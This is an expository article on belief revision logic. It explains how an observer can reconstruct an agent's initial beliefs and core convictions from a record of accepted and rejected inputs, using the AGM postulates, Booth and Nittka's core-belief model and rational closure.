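# Attributing beliefs to an agent from which inputs it accepts or rejects

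## The observer's problem and the terms it needs

Belief revision is the study of how an agent, which may be a person or a program, should change its beliefs when it receives information that may contradict them. It has been a separate field since the mid-1980s, with roots in philosophy and database maintenance. In most of the theory, the theorist starts from a known set of beliefs, adds new information and works out what the agent should believe next. An observer sees only what the agent hears and a little of what it believes afterwards, and has to infer the rest.

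Suppose someone tells Ann that Manchester is the home of the Beatles, and she does not believe it. *A Method for Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs from Observations* (Nittka and Booth, 2008) uses the same sentence as an example of news that an agent rejects. Ann's rejection alone shows almost nothing about what she believed before. She may have misheard, or think the speaker a liar, or enjoy contradicting people. But if the observer assumes that Ann accepts any news compatible with her beliefs, the observer can conclude that she already believed Manchester was not the home of the Beatles. The observer still can't tell why she believed this. She may have thought the Beatles came from Liverpool, or (wrongly) from London.

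A sentence that the agent hears is an *input*. The agent *accepts* an input if it believes the sentence immediately afterwards, and *rejects* it if it does not. About an agent that has received a series of inputs, the observer would like to know three things:

- What did the agent believe before the first input?
- What else did it believe after each input, beyond the part the observer saw?
- What will it believe after the next one?

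Revision theorists had mostly passed over these questions because they took the starting beliefs as given and asked what an agent *should* believe next. In *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations* (2005), the computer scientists Booth and Nittka asked what an observed agent *does* believe. Their approach, which they called reverse engineering, was to assume a rule by which the agent revises its beliefs, then look for a starting point from which that rule would have produced the agent's responses. They thought a dialogue system could use this to keep a running model of what its user believes, treating its own statements as the inputs and the user's replies as the evidence. They also had courts in mind, which often have to settle who knew what, and when, by reconstructing a person's state of mind from what they heard and how they reacted. In *A Method for Reasoning about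 other Agents' Beliefs from Observations*, a short 2007 abstract that shares its title with the later paper, Nittka and Booth added the question of which inputs the agent accepted, since its responses often leave that unclear.

### Belief sets and the AGM account of revision

The theory represents beliefs as sentences. A *belief set* is everything an agent believes at a moment, together with everything that follows logically from it. If Ann believes that the Beatles came from Liverpool and that Liverpool is in England, her belief set also contains the sentence that the Beatles came from England, even if she has never thought of it. This is an idealisation, since nobody reasons this well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi defended it by reading a belief set as what a person is committed to believing, which is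 more than they actually have in mind.

The sentences are written in propositional logic, where letters such as p and q stand for whole statements and a few symbols combine them. Greek letters such as φ and θ stand for any sentence, simple or compound.

| Symbol | Reading |
|---|---|
| ¬p | not p |
| p ∧ q | p and q |
| p ∨ q | p or q, or both |
| p → q | if p then q; false only when p is true and q is false |
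| p ↔ q | p and q are both true or both false |
| ⊤ | a sentence that is true whatever the facts |
| ⊥ | a contradiction |
| φ ⊢ θ | θ follows logically from φ (φ *entails* θ) |
| φ ≡ θ | φ and θ entail each other |

The arrow (→) is weaker than the everyday "if". Anyone who believes ¬p also believes p → q, for any q. A contradiction entails every sentence, so an agent with inconsistent beliefs would believe everything, and the theory includes measures to prevent this.

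The standard account of how a belief set should change is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It is normative because its postulates are conditions that a rational change of belief must meet. In AGM, an agent can do three things with a sentence p. It can add p and remove nothing (*expansion*, written K + p, where K is the belief set), stop believing p (*contraction*), or add p and remove whatever it must to keep the result consistent (*revision*, written K ∗ p). Revising by p amounts to contracting by ¬p and then expanding by p.

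Suppose Ann is more docile this time. She believes that the Beatles' home was Liverpool and that a band has only one home, and she now accepts that their home was Manchester. She cannot keep both of her old beliefs, but AGM does not determine which one she gives up. In its construction of contraction, the agent considers the largest parts of its belief set that do not entail the unwanted sentence, picks the ones it values most, and keeps what those have in common. The postulates limit this choice but otherwise leave it to the agent.

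Two of the postulates matter most to an observer. *Success* is the requirement that the agent believe every input:

p ∈ K ∗ p

*Vacuity* covers the case where the input contradicts nothing the agent believes. The agent then simply adds it, draws the consequences and keeps all its old beliefs:

if ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, success is the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision, since an agent may reasonably find some claims so implausible that nothing could bring it to believe them. An observer has a more direct reason to drop the postulate, because it rules out Ann's refusal. Revision theorists call a rule that lets an agent reject inputs *non-prioritised*. Booth and Nittka chose such a rule, in which the agent has core beliefs that no input can remove and rejects any input that contradicts them.

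Once success is no longer assumed, vacuity alone justifies the inference about Ann. Here m stands for "Manchester is the home of the Beatles". If she had not believed ¬m beforehand, then by vacuity her new belief set would be K + m, which contains m. She does not believe m, so she did believe ¬m beforehand.

An acceptance does not support the same kind of inference. If Ann had come away believing m, she might have believed it all along, had no opinion, or believed ¬m and changed her mind. So the observer learns more about an agent's earlier view of the input sentence from a single rejection than from a single acceptance, but only if vacuity holds. Vacuity fails, for example, for a cautious listener who hears a stranger's claim, finds nothing in her beliefs against it, and still does not believe it.

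### Why a belief set is not enough

AGM's postulates describe one change to one belief set. An observer usually has a series of inputs, and a belief set alone doesn't determine how an agent's beliefs will change over a series, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Let p be the sentence that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy, and q the sentence that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe believes p and, independently, q. Bob believes p, and also believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy exactly if her party supports it (p ↔ q). Abe's two beliefs have the same logical consequences as Bob's two, so the men have identical belief sets. Now both learn, and accept, that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, but Bob concludes that she will not.

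If the observer had questioned Abe and Bob about the party and Smith beforehand, they would have given the same answers. Their responses differed only once they heard the news about the party. The observer therefore has to reconstruct more than a list of beliefs. An agent's *epistemic state* determines its future responses, and it consists of the agent's belief set together with whatever governs how that set will change. Each input also changes the epistemic state, so Bob's response to a second piece of news may depend on how the first one affected him.

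Researchers disagree about how an agent's state should change when it revises its beliefs. The computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed the best-known postulates for repeated revision in 1997. There are now many rules for carrying it out, but not much agreement on which of them are adequate. This creates a practical difficulty for the observer, because two rules can lead from the same starting state to different beliefs. An observer can therefore infer different starting states from the same responses, depending on which rule they assume.

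The example also explains why it helps to watch an agent over time. The agent may care only about its final beliefs, but Nittka and Booth stress that the intermediate steps are the observer's evidence.

### The record and how to read it

The observer's evidence takes the form of a *record*, a list with one entry for each input, in the order in which the agent received them:

⟨(φ₁, θ₁, D₁), (φ₂, θ₂, D₂), …, (φₙ, θₙ, Dₙ)⟩

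In each entry, φ is the input, θ is a sentence that the agent believed after receiving it, and D is a finite set of sentences that the agent did not believe then. The record of beliefs may be incomplete, since the agent will normally have believed much more than θ. The observer has no direct information about whether the agent believed a sentence that neither follows from θ nor entails a member of D. An observer who saw no sign of what the agent believed writes ⊤ for θ, since every agent believes ⊤. An observer who knows of no sentence that the agent did not believe leaves D empty (∅).

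*Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs* (Booth and Nittka, 2008) added the set D, which the 2005 work lacked. If a user in conversation responds to a statement by sincerely asking whether δ is true, the user believes neither δ nor ¬δ, so both go into D. Without D, a record cannot express that an agent does not believe a sentence, which is a weaker condition than believing its negation.

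Nothing in an entry states outright whether the agent accepted the input. Sometimes the observer can work it out:

- If θ entails φ, the agent accepted the input.
- If θ entails ¬φ, the agent rejected it, since a consistent agent that believes ¬φ does not believe φ.
- If φ entails some sentence in D, the agent also rejected it. Had it believed φ, it would have believed everything that follows from φ, including the sentence in D.
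- In any other case the entry leaves the matter undetermined.

Suppose that Ann hears m and replies that they were from Manchester and that the city should build them a museum. If u stands for "the city should build a museum", the entry is (m, m ∧ u, ∅), and she has accepted the input. If she replies that they were certainly not from Manchester, the entry is (m, ¬m, ∅), and she has rejected it. In the opening example, the observer knew only that she did not believe m. That entry is (m, ⊤, {m}), and it counts as a rejection because m entails itself.

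Rejection can be less visible than this. Suppose Ann is told that the Beatles came from Manchester and that John Lennon went to school there (m ∧ s), and she asks whether Lennon really went to school in Manchester. The entry is (m ∧ s, ⊤, {s, ¬s}). She has rejected the input as a whole, because m ∧ s entails s and she does not believe s. These rules do not determine whether she believes m.

Finally, suppose she responds to m by remarking that they were a wonderful band. If b stands for that remark, the entry is (m, b, ∅). Since b entails neither m nor ¬m, and D is empty, she may have accepted the input or left it unchallenged out of politeness.

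A later entry can sometimes decide what an earlier one leaves open. Suppose the speaker tells Ann a second time that the Beatles came from Manchester, and now she denies it. The record is ⟨(m, b, ∅), (m, ¬m, ∅)⟩. She rejected the second input, so by vacuity she believed ¬m just before it. Nothing else had reached her since the first input, so she already believed ¬m immediately after that one. Her beliefs are consistent, so she did not believe m then, which means she had rejected the first input even though she replied with a compliment to the band. By vacuity again, she believed ¬m before the first input.

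### What the observer assumes

That small argument relied on several conditions that are easy to overlook. Nittka and Booth list their own conditions and say that many would have to be weakened or dropped in real applications.

They assume a static world, in which all the inputs and all the agent's beliefs concern the same unchanging state of affairs. Without this assumption, the same words can call for different responses. Suppose an agent knows that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. If she hears "there is a book on the table" as a description of that same situation, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If the sentence instead means that somebody has just put a book there, she should conclude nothing about the magazine. An observer who recorded only the sentence would misinterpret her response in one of the two cases.

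The record can contain only propositional sentences. This excludes degrees of confidence and beliefs about other people's beliefs, so an agent that is 60 per cent sure has to be recorded as believing or not believing. Somebody must also have already turned the agent's words into θ and D, which may be the hardest part with real conversation. "Manchester, really?" could be a sincere question, which puts m and ¬m into D, or a sarcastic denial, which makes ¬m the θ of the entry.

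They assume a sincere agent, which may say less than it believes but never says what it does not believe. This assumption seems reasonable for a dialogue system helping a willing user. It is poorly suited to the legal use that Booth and Nittka proposed in 2005, because a person whose guilt depends on what he knew has a strong reason to misreport it.

Booth and Nittka assume that the record contains every input the agent received between the first and the last. In their 2005 paper, they describe this as having "kept our eye on" the agent the whole time. If Ann had read a biography of the Beatles between the two conversations in the last example, she could have accepted m in the first and learned that it was false before the second, so the inference about her original beliefs would no longer hold.

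Nittka and Booth also assume that the agent revises by one fixed rule, which the observer knows. The agent does not become more sceptical halfway through or learn except by taking in the inputs, which is why they regard their records as covering short periods. They also set aside differences between sources, and their observer is passive, working with whatever inputs occur instead of choosing revealing ones. They warn that even under all these assumptions, there are strict limits on what an observer can safely conclude. The assumption of a known rule matters most, because the observer needs the rule to infer any prior belief from a response, and must choose one because the record does not identify it.

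## Choosing a model of how an agent accepts and rejects inputs

The record does not identify the agent's revision rule, so the observer has to choose one before looking for a starting state.

Booth and Nittka wanted a rule that covers a series of inputs and "preferably" also lets the agent reject some of them. If a record contains a rejection, the rule must allow rejection. The success postulate requires the agent to believe every input, so under it no starting state leads to Ann's entry (m, ⊤, {m}). An observer who assumed success would have to discard the entry or give up on explaining her.

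Several rules allow an agent to reject inputs. Booth and Nittka used one of them and said that their choice did not make the others less worth studying.

### The [ρ, c] model

The rule comes from Booth (2005), in *On the Logic of Iterated Non-prioritised Revision*. Booth and Nittka use a simplified version, in which an epistemic state has two parts. The sentence c sums up the agent's core beliefs, which no input can remove. The sequence ρ lists the other sentences the agent has received, oldest first. To revise by φ, the agent adds φ to the end of ρ and does nothing else:

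[ρ, c] ∗ φ = [ρ·φ, c]

The dot means "followed by". The agent reasons only when it works out what it believes. It starts from c and goes through ρ from the newest sentence to the oldest, keeping each sentence that is consistent with everything it has kept so far and skipping the others. Its belief set is everything that follows from the sentences it kept.

Formally, a function f turns a sequence into a single sentence, beginning at the right-hand end:

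f(β₁) = β₁

f(βₖ, …, β₁) = βₖ ∧ f(βₖ₋₁, …, β₁), if this is consistent

f(βₖ, …, β₁) = f(βₖ₋₁, …, β₁), otherwise

The agent's belief set, Bel([ρ, c]), consists of the consequences of f(ρ·c). Since c comes last in the sequence, the agent considers it first and always believes it.

Nittka and Booth give an example with core ¬p, an empty ρ, and the inputs q, q → p and p. To make it concrete, let Ann be the agent, let p be "the Beatles came from Manchester", and let q be "John Lennon went to school in Manchester".

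| Input | Sentences in the order Ann considers them | Sentences she skips | What she believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | ¬p | none | ¬p |
| q | ¬p, q | none | q ∧ ¬p |
| q → p | ¬p, q → p, q | q | ¬q ∧ ¬p |
| p | ¬p, p, q → p, q | p, q | ¬q ∧ ¬p |

The last column is her *belief trace*, the sequence of belief sets from before the first input to after the last. Ann first accepts the claim about Lennon's school. She then hears and accepts that if Lennon went to school in Manchester, the band came from there. She can't believe this together with q and ¬p, so she concludes that Lennon did not go to school in Manchester. When somebody finally tells her that the band came from Manchester, she rejects the claim and her beliefs stay as they were.

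An agent that follows this rule skips a sentence that doesn't fit and carries on to older ones. Friedman and Halpern's *Belief Revision* repeats an example from Darwiche and Pearl in which this makes a difference. Someone sees a strange animal and takes it for a bird, then sees that it is red. An expert then tells her that it is a mammal. Under the [ρ, c] rule, she drops "it is a bird" and still believes that the animal is red. Under a rival rule by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, she would also forget the colour, because the expert's statement cancels the first conflicting input and every input after it. Friedman and Halpern find that unreasonable, which seems right.

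Skipped sentences stay in ρ, so a later input can lead the agent to believe them. Chopra, Georgatos and Parikh, in *Relevance Sensitive Non-Monotonic Inference on Belief Sequences*, also represent an agent by a list of what it has heard, and their example applies here too. Suppose an agent without core beliefs (c = ⊤) hears p, then ¬p ∧ ¬q, then p ∨ q. The second input makes it give up p. The third contradicts the second, so the agent now skips ¬p ∧ ¬q and believes p again, although nobody has repeated it. An observer who sees a new belief should therefore not assume that the latest input entailed it.

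### What the model commits the agent to

An agent in a state [ρ, c] rejects an input exactly when the input contradicts the core c, and a rejected input changes none of its beliefs. From vacuity, the observer could infer only that Ann believed ¬m just before she rejected m, but under the [ρ, c] model her core must entail ¬m, so she believed ¬m throughout the record and will go on believing it. The model attributes every rejection to the core, even one that really came from distrust of the speaker.

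The stronger inference depends on the strong assumption that the agent's core beliefs stay fixed. If Ann rejects m and then accepts it when she hears it again, the record is ⟨(m, ⊤, {m}), (m, m, ∅)⟩, and no [ρ, c] state explains it. In Booth's account, the agent keeps rejecting the sentence however often it hears it. He concedes that one might expect repetition to weaken a core belief until it eventually drops out of the core. He considers a fixed core more reasonable when all the inputs come from a single source that is repeating itself.

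The model also doesn't allow an agent to suspend judgement about an input it has heard. When the agent works backwards through its inputs and reaches φ, it believes φ if φ is consistent with what it has kept so far. Otherwise, what it has kept already entails ¬φ, so it believes ¬φ. Once it has heard φ, it therefore always believes φ or ¬φ, though it may later switch from one to the other. The simplest record that Booth and Nittka found impossible to explain is (p, ⊤, {p, ¬p}), in which the agent hears p and then believes neither p nor ¬p.

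This is awkward for a dialogue system, because if Ann answers the claim about Manchester with a sincere "really?", both m and ¬m go into D and the observer can find no explanation for an ordinary reply. She can still be unsure about part of what she heard. If she hears that the Beatles came from Manchester and that Lennon went to school there (m ∧ s), and asks only about the school, the core ¬m explains her response, because she then rejects the conjunction and has no opinion on s.

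An input that the agent accepts is hard to dislodge. Booth and Nittka express this through a property called *recalcitrance*, where ⊬ means "does not entail":

if c ⊬ λ₂ → ¬λ₁, then Bel([ρ, c] ∗ λ₁ ∗ λ₂) ⊢ λ₁

After hearing λ₁ and then λ₂, the agent still believes λ₁ unless λ₂ contradicts it given the core, because the agent considers the two newest inputs before anything else in ρ. Several later inputs can together make the agent give up an earlier one, even if none of them would do so alone. For example, if an agent with no core beliefs hears q, then r, then r → ¬q, it gives up q, although q is compatible with each of the other two inputs.

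Recalcitrance lets an observer learn about an agent's core even if the agent never rejects an input. Suppose the observer doesn't know Ann's core, and sees her accept q and then stop believing it on hearing q → p. By recalcitrance, her core and q → p together entail ¬q, so her core must rule out p ∧ q. The observer therefore knows that she will never believe both that Lennon went to school in Manchester and that the band came from there.

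The same property gives the newest acceptable input priority over everything the agent believes outside its core, so a casual remark can overturn something the agent has believed for years on good evidence. Nittka and Booth acknowledge that this treats newer inputs as more reliable, an assumption they call "highly debatable".

Chopra and colleagues order the list differently. Their agent gives priority to sentences relevant to the question it is answering, and uses recency only to settle ties. If it has heard p ∧ q and then r ∧ ¬q, it says yes when asked about p and yes when asked about r, although the two answers depend on incompatible inputs. Given the same inputs, a [ρ, c] agent with no core beliefs would skip p ∧ q and have no opinion on p. Chopra and colleagues point out that people often think about unrelated matters in isolation. They may well be right, but an observer who allowed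 for this could no longer combine an agent's answers into one belief set.

### Rival accounts of rejection

In 1997, before Booth's model, the logician David Makinson proposed *screened revision*, which also protects some beliefs from revision. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, the agent first decides on a priori grounds whether to revise, and then revises in a way that protects the a priori material.

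*Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) describes how the agent makes that first decision. The agent has a set A of potential core beliefs, and its actual core is the members of A that it currently believes, A ∩ K. It revises K by an input α if α is consistent with A ∩ K, and otherwise leaves K unchanged. If A stays the same over time, an agent that comes to believe a member of A will protect it from then on. In the [ρ, c] model, nothing ever enters the core, so the agent can't learn something and then refuse to give it up.

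Hansson and colleagues then generalise the idea. In *credibility-limited revision* the agent has a set of sentences that it finds credible, here called Cred, and an ordinary AGM revision ∗. Its response to α is:

K ∘ α = K ∗ α, if α is in Cred

K ∘ α = K, otherwise

The agent either believes the input or changes nothing, a property they call *relative success*. Revision with a core is the special case in which a sentence is credible exactly when the core does not entail its negation. They prove that this special case amounts to three conditions on Cred:

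- Whatever follows from a credible sentence is credible.
- If α ∨ β is credible, then α is credible or β is.
- No contradiction is credible.

The condition on α ∨ β excludes some sensible people. Suppose Ann trusts two colleagues, Bill and Carol. She would not believe anyone who told her that Bill took the missing money, or that Carol did, but she would believe that one of them took it if only those two had a key. Under the [ρ, c] model, her core would have to entail that Bill is innocent and that Carol is innocent, so she would also have to reject the news that one of them took the money.

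Credibility-limited revision can describe Ann, but it is too permissive if the observer may leave any sentence out of Cred. The observer could then explain every rejection by saying that she did not find the sentence credible, which shows nothing about what she believed. Inferring from a rejection that she already believed the opposite requires vacuity. Hansson and colleagues show that vacuity corresponds to the further condition that every sentence compatible with the agent's beliefs is credible. The [ρ, c] model satisfies this condition because the agent believes its own core.

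Booth, Fermé and colleagues later adapted the approach to series of inputs in *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic*. In a further extension, they describe a response that no fixed core can produce. A painter does not think that her painting is good. She shows it to one person after another, and they all praise it. At first she is unmoved, then she comes to accept that it might be good, and after that one more favourable opinion changes her mind.

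There is also a large literature on belief bases, which are sets of sentences not closed under logical consequence. *Credibility-limited Base Revision* distinguishes twenty classes of credibility-limited rules for belief bases alone. An observer who wants to assume "a rational rule that allows rejection" still has many rules to choose from.

All these agents accept or reject an input as a whole. In *selective revision*, which Fermé and Hansson (1999), in *Selective revision*, proposed, the agent can accept part of it. The agent applies a function g to the input and then carries out an AGM revision by the result:

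K ∘ α = K ∗ g(α)

Typically α entails g(α), so the agent takes in something that the input implies and ignores the rest.

An example from Hansson and colleagues brings out the difference. Let p now be "a dinosaur is alive in Australia" and q "a tree is alive in Australia whose species dates back to the dinosaurs". The agent's core is ¬p, it has no other beliefs, and it hears p ∧ q. Under the [ρ, c] model it rejects the whole input and still has no opinion about the tree. Screened revision gives the same result, and so does credibility-limited revision if p ∧ q is not credible. Under selective revision the result depends on g:

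| What the agent takes from p ∧ q | What it believes afterwards |
|---|---|
| nothing (⊤) | ¬p |
| q | ¬p ∧ q |
| p ↔ q | ¬p ∧ ¬q |

Most people would accept q. But p ∧ q also entails p ↔ q, and an agent that accepts only this from the report, perhaps because it thinks the two claims are either both true or both false, concludes that there is no such tree. Logic alone does not determine which part of an input is believable, so an observer who assumes selective revision also has to know g.

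The choice of rule affects what the observer concludes about the agent's earlier beliefs. Suppose the agent responds to p ∧ q by saying that there are no dinosaurs but there is such a tree. An observer who assumes the [ρ, c] model must conclude that the agent already believed in the tree, since a rejected input leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. Under selective revision, the agent may have just learned about the tree from p ∧ q.

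The observer can get a similar result within the [ρ, c] model by recording the speaker's sentence as two inputs, p and then q, so that the agent rejects p and accepts q. Chopra and colleagues point out that how the observer divides the inputs matters even when the agent accepts everything. If an agent without core beliefs hears p and q separately and then learns ¬p, it keeps q, but if it heard them as one conjunction, it loses both. Real conversation doesn't come divided into inputs, so whoever records it chooses how to divide it, perhaps without noticing.

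### Whether any belief is untouchable

The philosopher W. V. Quine held that beliefs form a web in which each supports others. On his view, a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by making suitable changes elsewhere in the web, but no belief is immune to revision.

Ann's response to the story about Lennon's school fits the first half of this well, because she kept her belief about Manchester by giving up a belief about Lennon. The second half is an objection to the idea of a core. If a person can rationally revise every belief, it seems wrong to model a rational agent as having beliefs that no input could remove.

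Part of the answer is that the observer needs to know only what the agent will not give up during this record. Quine himself allowed that people hold some beliefs more stubbornly than others, because giving them up would disturb so many other beliefs. In a short conversation, the observer cannot distinguish a belief that the agent would abandon only after years of contrary evidence from one it would never abandon. This defence is weaker for longer records.

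Booth also makes the core revisable by adding a second kind of input, a core input, which the agent always accepts and places in its core. He suggests that the agent might treat information from a highly trusted source, such as its own observation, as a core input. The agent keeps separate lists of core inputs and ordinary inputs. It works out its core by going backwards through the core inputs and keeping what is consistent, then continues backwards through the ordinary inputs in the same way.

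In Booth's example, a six-year-old boy comes home and says he had lunch at school with King Gustav. Let k be "the King was at a local school" and l "the boy had lunch there with the King". The boy's parent is firmly convinced that the King does not visit local schools, and that the boy could have had lunch with the King there only if the King was there. So the core inputs are (¬k, l → k), which together entail ¬l. The boy's story goes into the list of ordinary inputs, but the parent rejects it.

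The television news then reports that the King made a surprise visit to a local school. The parent trusts the news and treats k as a core input, so the list becomes (¬k, l → k, k). Working backwards through this list, the parent keeps k and l → k and drops ¬k. Nothing in the core now contradicts l, so the parent believes l on reaching it in the ordinary list, even though the boy has said nothing more.

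This answers Quine's objection, since new information can now remove any core belief that is not a logical truth. But it makes the observer's work harder, because the record doesn't show which inputs the agent treated as core inputs. An observer free to choose them could explain many changes of mind by supposing that some input had changed the core. A rejection would also no longer show that the agent believed the opposite throughout the record. Booth and Nittka mention revisable cores in a footnote to their 2008 article but leave them aside.

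### What it means to accept an input

Friedman and Halpern complain more generally that revision theorists have written down postulates with brief justifications, without describing the situation they have in mind, including what status new information has when it reaches the agent.

The success postulate is one of Friedman and Halpern's examples. Peter Gärdenfors, one of the founders of AGM, assumed that revision begins after the agent has accepted the new sentence. The postulate is reasonable on that reading, but the theory then leaves out how the agent decides what to accept. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a very light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She probably won't conclude from one trial that weight makes no difference, but she may after several.

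An agent may treat what it observes as knowledge. Its observations are then always true, so it can never observe φ and later ¬φ. Alternatively, the agent may weigh an observation against what it already believes, and may reject it.

The [ρ, c] model belongs with the competitive view, and it meets part of the complaint because it includes a test for acceptance. It also allows hearing something you already believe to matter, an effect that Friedman and Halpern think many theorists overlook. Suppose ρ is (p, q) and c is ⊤, so the agent believes both p and q. If it now hears ¬p ∨ ¬q, it keeps q, the more recent of the two, and gives up p. If it first hears p again, its beliefs don't change, but p is now the more recent, so on hearing ¬p ∨ ¬q it gives up q instead.

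However, this model can't describe the scientist at Pisa, because it doesn't allow evidence to build up. The agent always rejects an input that contradicts its core, and always gives up a belief outside the core when an input contradicts it. If the scientist's belief about heavy objects is in her core, no number of experiments will change her mind. If it isn't, she will give it up the first time she takes in the sentence that weight makes no difference.

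Friedman and Halpern also describe how an agent can handle an unreliable sensor. The agent takes the reading itself as certain and reasons separately about whether it matches the world. One can treat a speaker the same way. Ann hears a man say that the Beatles came from Manchester (m). She is certain that he said it, so if the input is "he said m", she accepts it and the success postulate causes no problem. If the input is m itself, she rejects it. Booth and Nittka's records contain only m, so they don't show the observer what Ann thinks of the man.

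## Reconstructing what the agent believed at the start

Under the [ρ, c] model, an observer who knew the agent's initial sequence ρ and core c could calculate its beliefs at every later point. The observer knows neither and has to infer both from the record. An *explanation* of a record is an initial state [ρ, c], with a consistent core, such that an agent that starts in that state believes θ after each input and does not believe any member of D.

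A record usually has many explanations. Booth and Nittka prefer one that attributes to the agent only the beliefs needed to explain the record. They first find the best ρ for a given core, and then use that method to find the best core.

### Reducing several inputs to one

When the agent works out its beliefs, it starts from c, goes back through the inputs in the record, and only then reaches ρ. By that point it has kept f(φ₁, …, φᵢ, c), and this sentence alone determines what it can still take from ρ. The agent would therefore have ended up with the same beliefs if somebody had told it that sentence in a single input:

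Bel([ρ, c] ∗ φ₁ ∗ … ∗ φᵢ) = Bel([ρ, c] ∗ f(φ₁, …, φᵢ, c))

Ann's core is that the Beatles did not come from Manchester (¬p). She hears that Lennon went to school there (q), and then that if he did, the band came from there (q → p). By the time she reaches ρ, she has kept ¬p ∧ ¬q. She would have ended up with the same beliefs if a speaker had told her ¬p ∧ ¬q instead, whatever ρ contains.

The two routes lead to the same beliefs but not to the same epistemic state, so the agent may respond differently to later inputs, just as it may when it hears p and q separately instead of p ∧ q. The observer therefore calculates the combined input for each entry from the first input onwards, instead of adding the newest input to the previous combination. Every entry then describes the agent's response to one sentence in the same initial state.

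A disposition to believe χ on hearing λ is a *conditional belief*, written λ ⇒ χ. The agent has it in the state [ρ, c] exactly when

Bel([ρ, c] ∗ λ) ⊢ χ

The idea of testing a conditional by adding its first half to one's beliefs comes from a footnote the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929. A conditional belief in χ given λ is different from a belief in λ → χ, since an agent may believe λ → χ solely because it believes ¬λ.

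The observer can now rewrite the record as two lists about the initial state. For each entry i, the agent has the conditional belief

f(φ₁, …, φᵢ, c) ⇒ θᵢ

and for each δ in Dᵢ it lacks the conditional belief

f(φ₁, …, φᵢ, c) ⇒ δ

The conditionals on the first list are *positive* and those on the second are *negative*. A negative conditional λ ⇒ δ means only that the agent would not believe δ on hearing λ. The agent might believe ¬δ or have no opinion about δ.

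*A note on the rational closure of knowledge bases* (Booth and Paris, 1998) has an example about a cake that can be written as a simple record. An agent with no core beliefs hears that a cake contains butter (b) and believes that it tastes good (t). The agent then hears that the cake also contains paraffin (w) and believes that it does not taste good. The record is ⟨(b, t, ∅), (w, ¬t, ∅)⟩, which becomes two positive conditionals, b ⇒ t and b ∧ w ⇒ ¬t.

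### Filling in the missing conditional beliefs

Together, the agent's initial conditional beliefs determine its response to every possible series of inputs. The record provides only a few of these beliefs, so the observer has to decide which others to attribute to the agent.

It would be natural to attribute only the conditionals shared by every agent that fits the lists. But there may be no single agent that could have exactly those, because of a condition called *rational monotonicity*:

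if λ ⇒ χ, and not λ ⇒ ¬ψ, then λ ∧ ψ ⇒ χ

If the agent would believe χ after hearing λ, and its beliefs would then be consistent with ψ, it would also believe χ after hearing λ and ψ together. Every [ρ, c] agent meets this condition, which is closely related to vacuity.

Suppose that the observer knows only b ⇒ t, and let r be "the cake is round". Some agents that fit would not conclude from b that the cake isn't round, so b ⇒ ¬r is not among the shared conditionals. Other agents that fit expect a cake with butter not to be round, and would have no view on its taste if it were, so b ∧ r ⇒ t is not shared either. The shared conditionals therefore violate rational monotonicity. If they had satisfied it, the observer could have attributed only those conditionals, but instead the observer has to choose one particular agent.

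In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (1992), Lehmann and Magidor proposed a choice called *rational closure*. They explain it through an argument between a man and a woman who have extended the same list of conditionals into different sets. He objects that her set contains a conditional that his lacks. She can reply that his set also contains a conditional that hers lacks, and that it concerns a situation he himself considers more usual than the one in her conditional. The rational closure is the set whose defender can answer every objection this way and can raise an unanswerable objection to any rival set.

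Booth and Paris give an equivalent description in terms of possible worlds, each of which makes every sentence either true or false. An agent ranks worlds by how natural it finds them, and has the conditional belief λ ⇒ χ if χ is true in all the most natural worlds where λ is true. The rational closure ranks every world as natural as the lists allow. If the only item is b ⇒ t, the agent treats every world as fully natural except those in which the cake contains butter and tastes bad. The lists contain nothing against round cakes, so the agent expects a round cake with butter to taste good.

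Booth and Paris defend this choice by imagining an expert who has shared essentially everything she knows about a subject. But an observer who has overheard three or four exchanges may have heard no hint of many of the agent's conditional beliefs, so for the observer the rational closure is a cautious default. Lehmann and Magidor thought that any satisfactory answer would include everything in the rational closure but might add to it. *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) similarly describes rational closure as the basic form of inference from conditionals but not the only acceptable one. Work on alternatives continues, for example in Booth and Varzinczak's *On the disjunctive rational closure of a conditional knowledge base*.

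### Calculating the rational closure

Lehmann and Magidor gave a procedure for positive conditionals, and Booth and Paris extended it to negative ones. Booth and Nittka use the extended version, which produces a sequence of sentences that can serve directly as ρ. It runs in rounds:

1. Take all the positive conditionals (C₀) and all the negative ones (N₀).
2. Turn each positive conditional λ ⇒ χ into the material implication λ → χ, and collect these in a set U₀.
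3. Look for negative conditionals that are *n-exceptional* for U₀. A negative conditional λ ⇒ χ is n-exceptional for a set U if U ∪ {λ} ⊢ χ, so that adding λ to U would produce the unwanted belief χ. For each one, add ¬λ to U₀. Check the remaining negative conditionals again after each addition, until there is nothing more to add.
4. Look for positive conditionals that are *p-exceptional* for U₀. A positive conditional λ ⇒ χ is p-exceptional for a set U if U ⊢ ¬λ, so that U rules out the very input the conditional is about.
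5. Carry the p-exceptional positive conditionals (C₁) and the n-exceptional negative ones (N₁) into the next round, and repeat the procedure to get U₁, U₂ and so on. Stop after a round that carries over everything it started with, which includes a round that starts with nothing.

Let αᵢ be the conjunction of all the sentences in Uᵢ, and let m be the number of the last round. The sequence is

ρ = (αₘ, …, α₁, α₀)

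Each of these layers follows from the one to its right, so α₀ is the strongest. When an agent without core beliefs hears λ, it goes through the layers from right to left, skips those that contradict λ, and keeps the first one that does not. The layers further left add nothing because they follow from the one it kept.

When the agent hears λ, it skips any layer that rules out λ, which explains the two tests. A weaker layer then has to produce the right response, so the procedure carries p-exceptional conditionals forward. If a layer would produce an unwanted belief when the agent hears λ, adding ¬λ to that layer makes the agent skip it.

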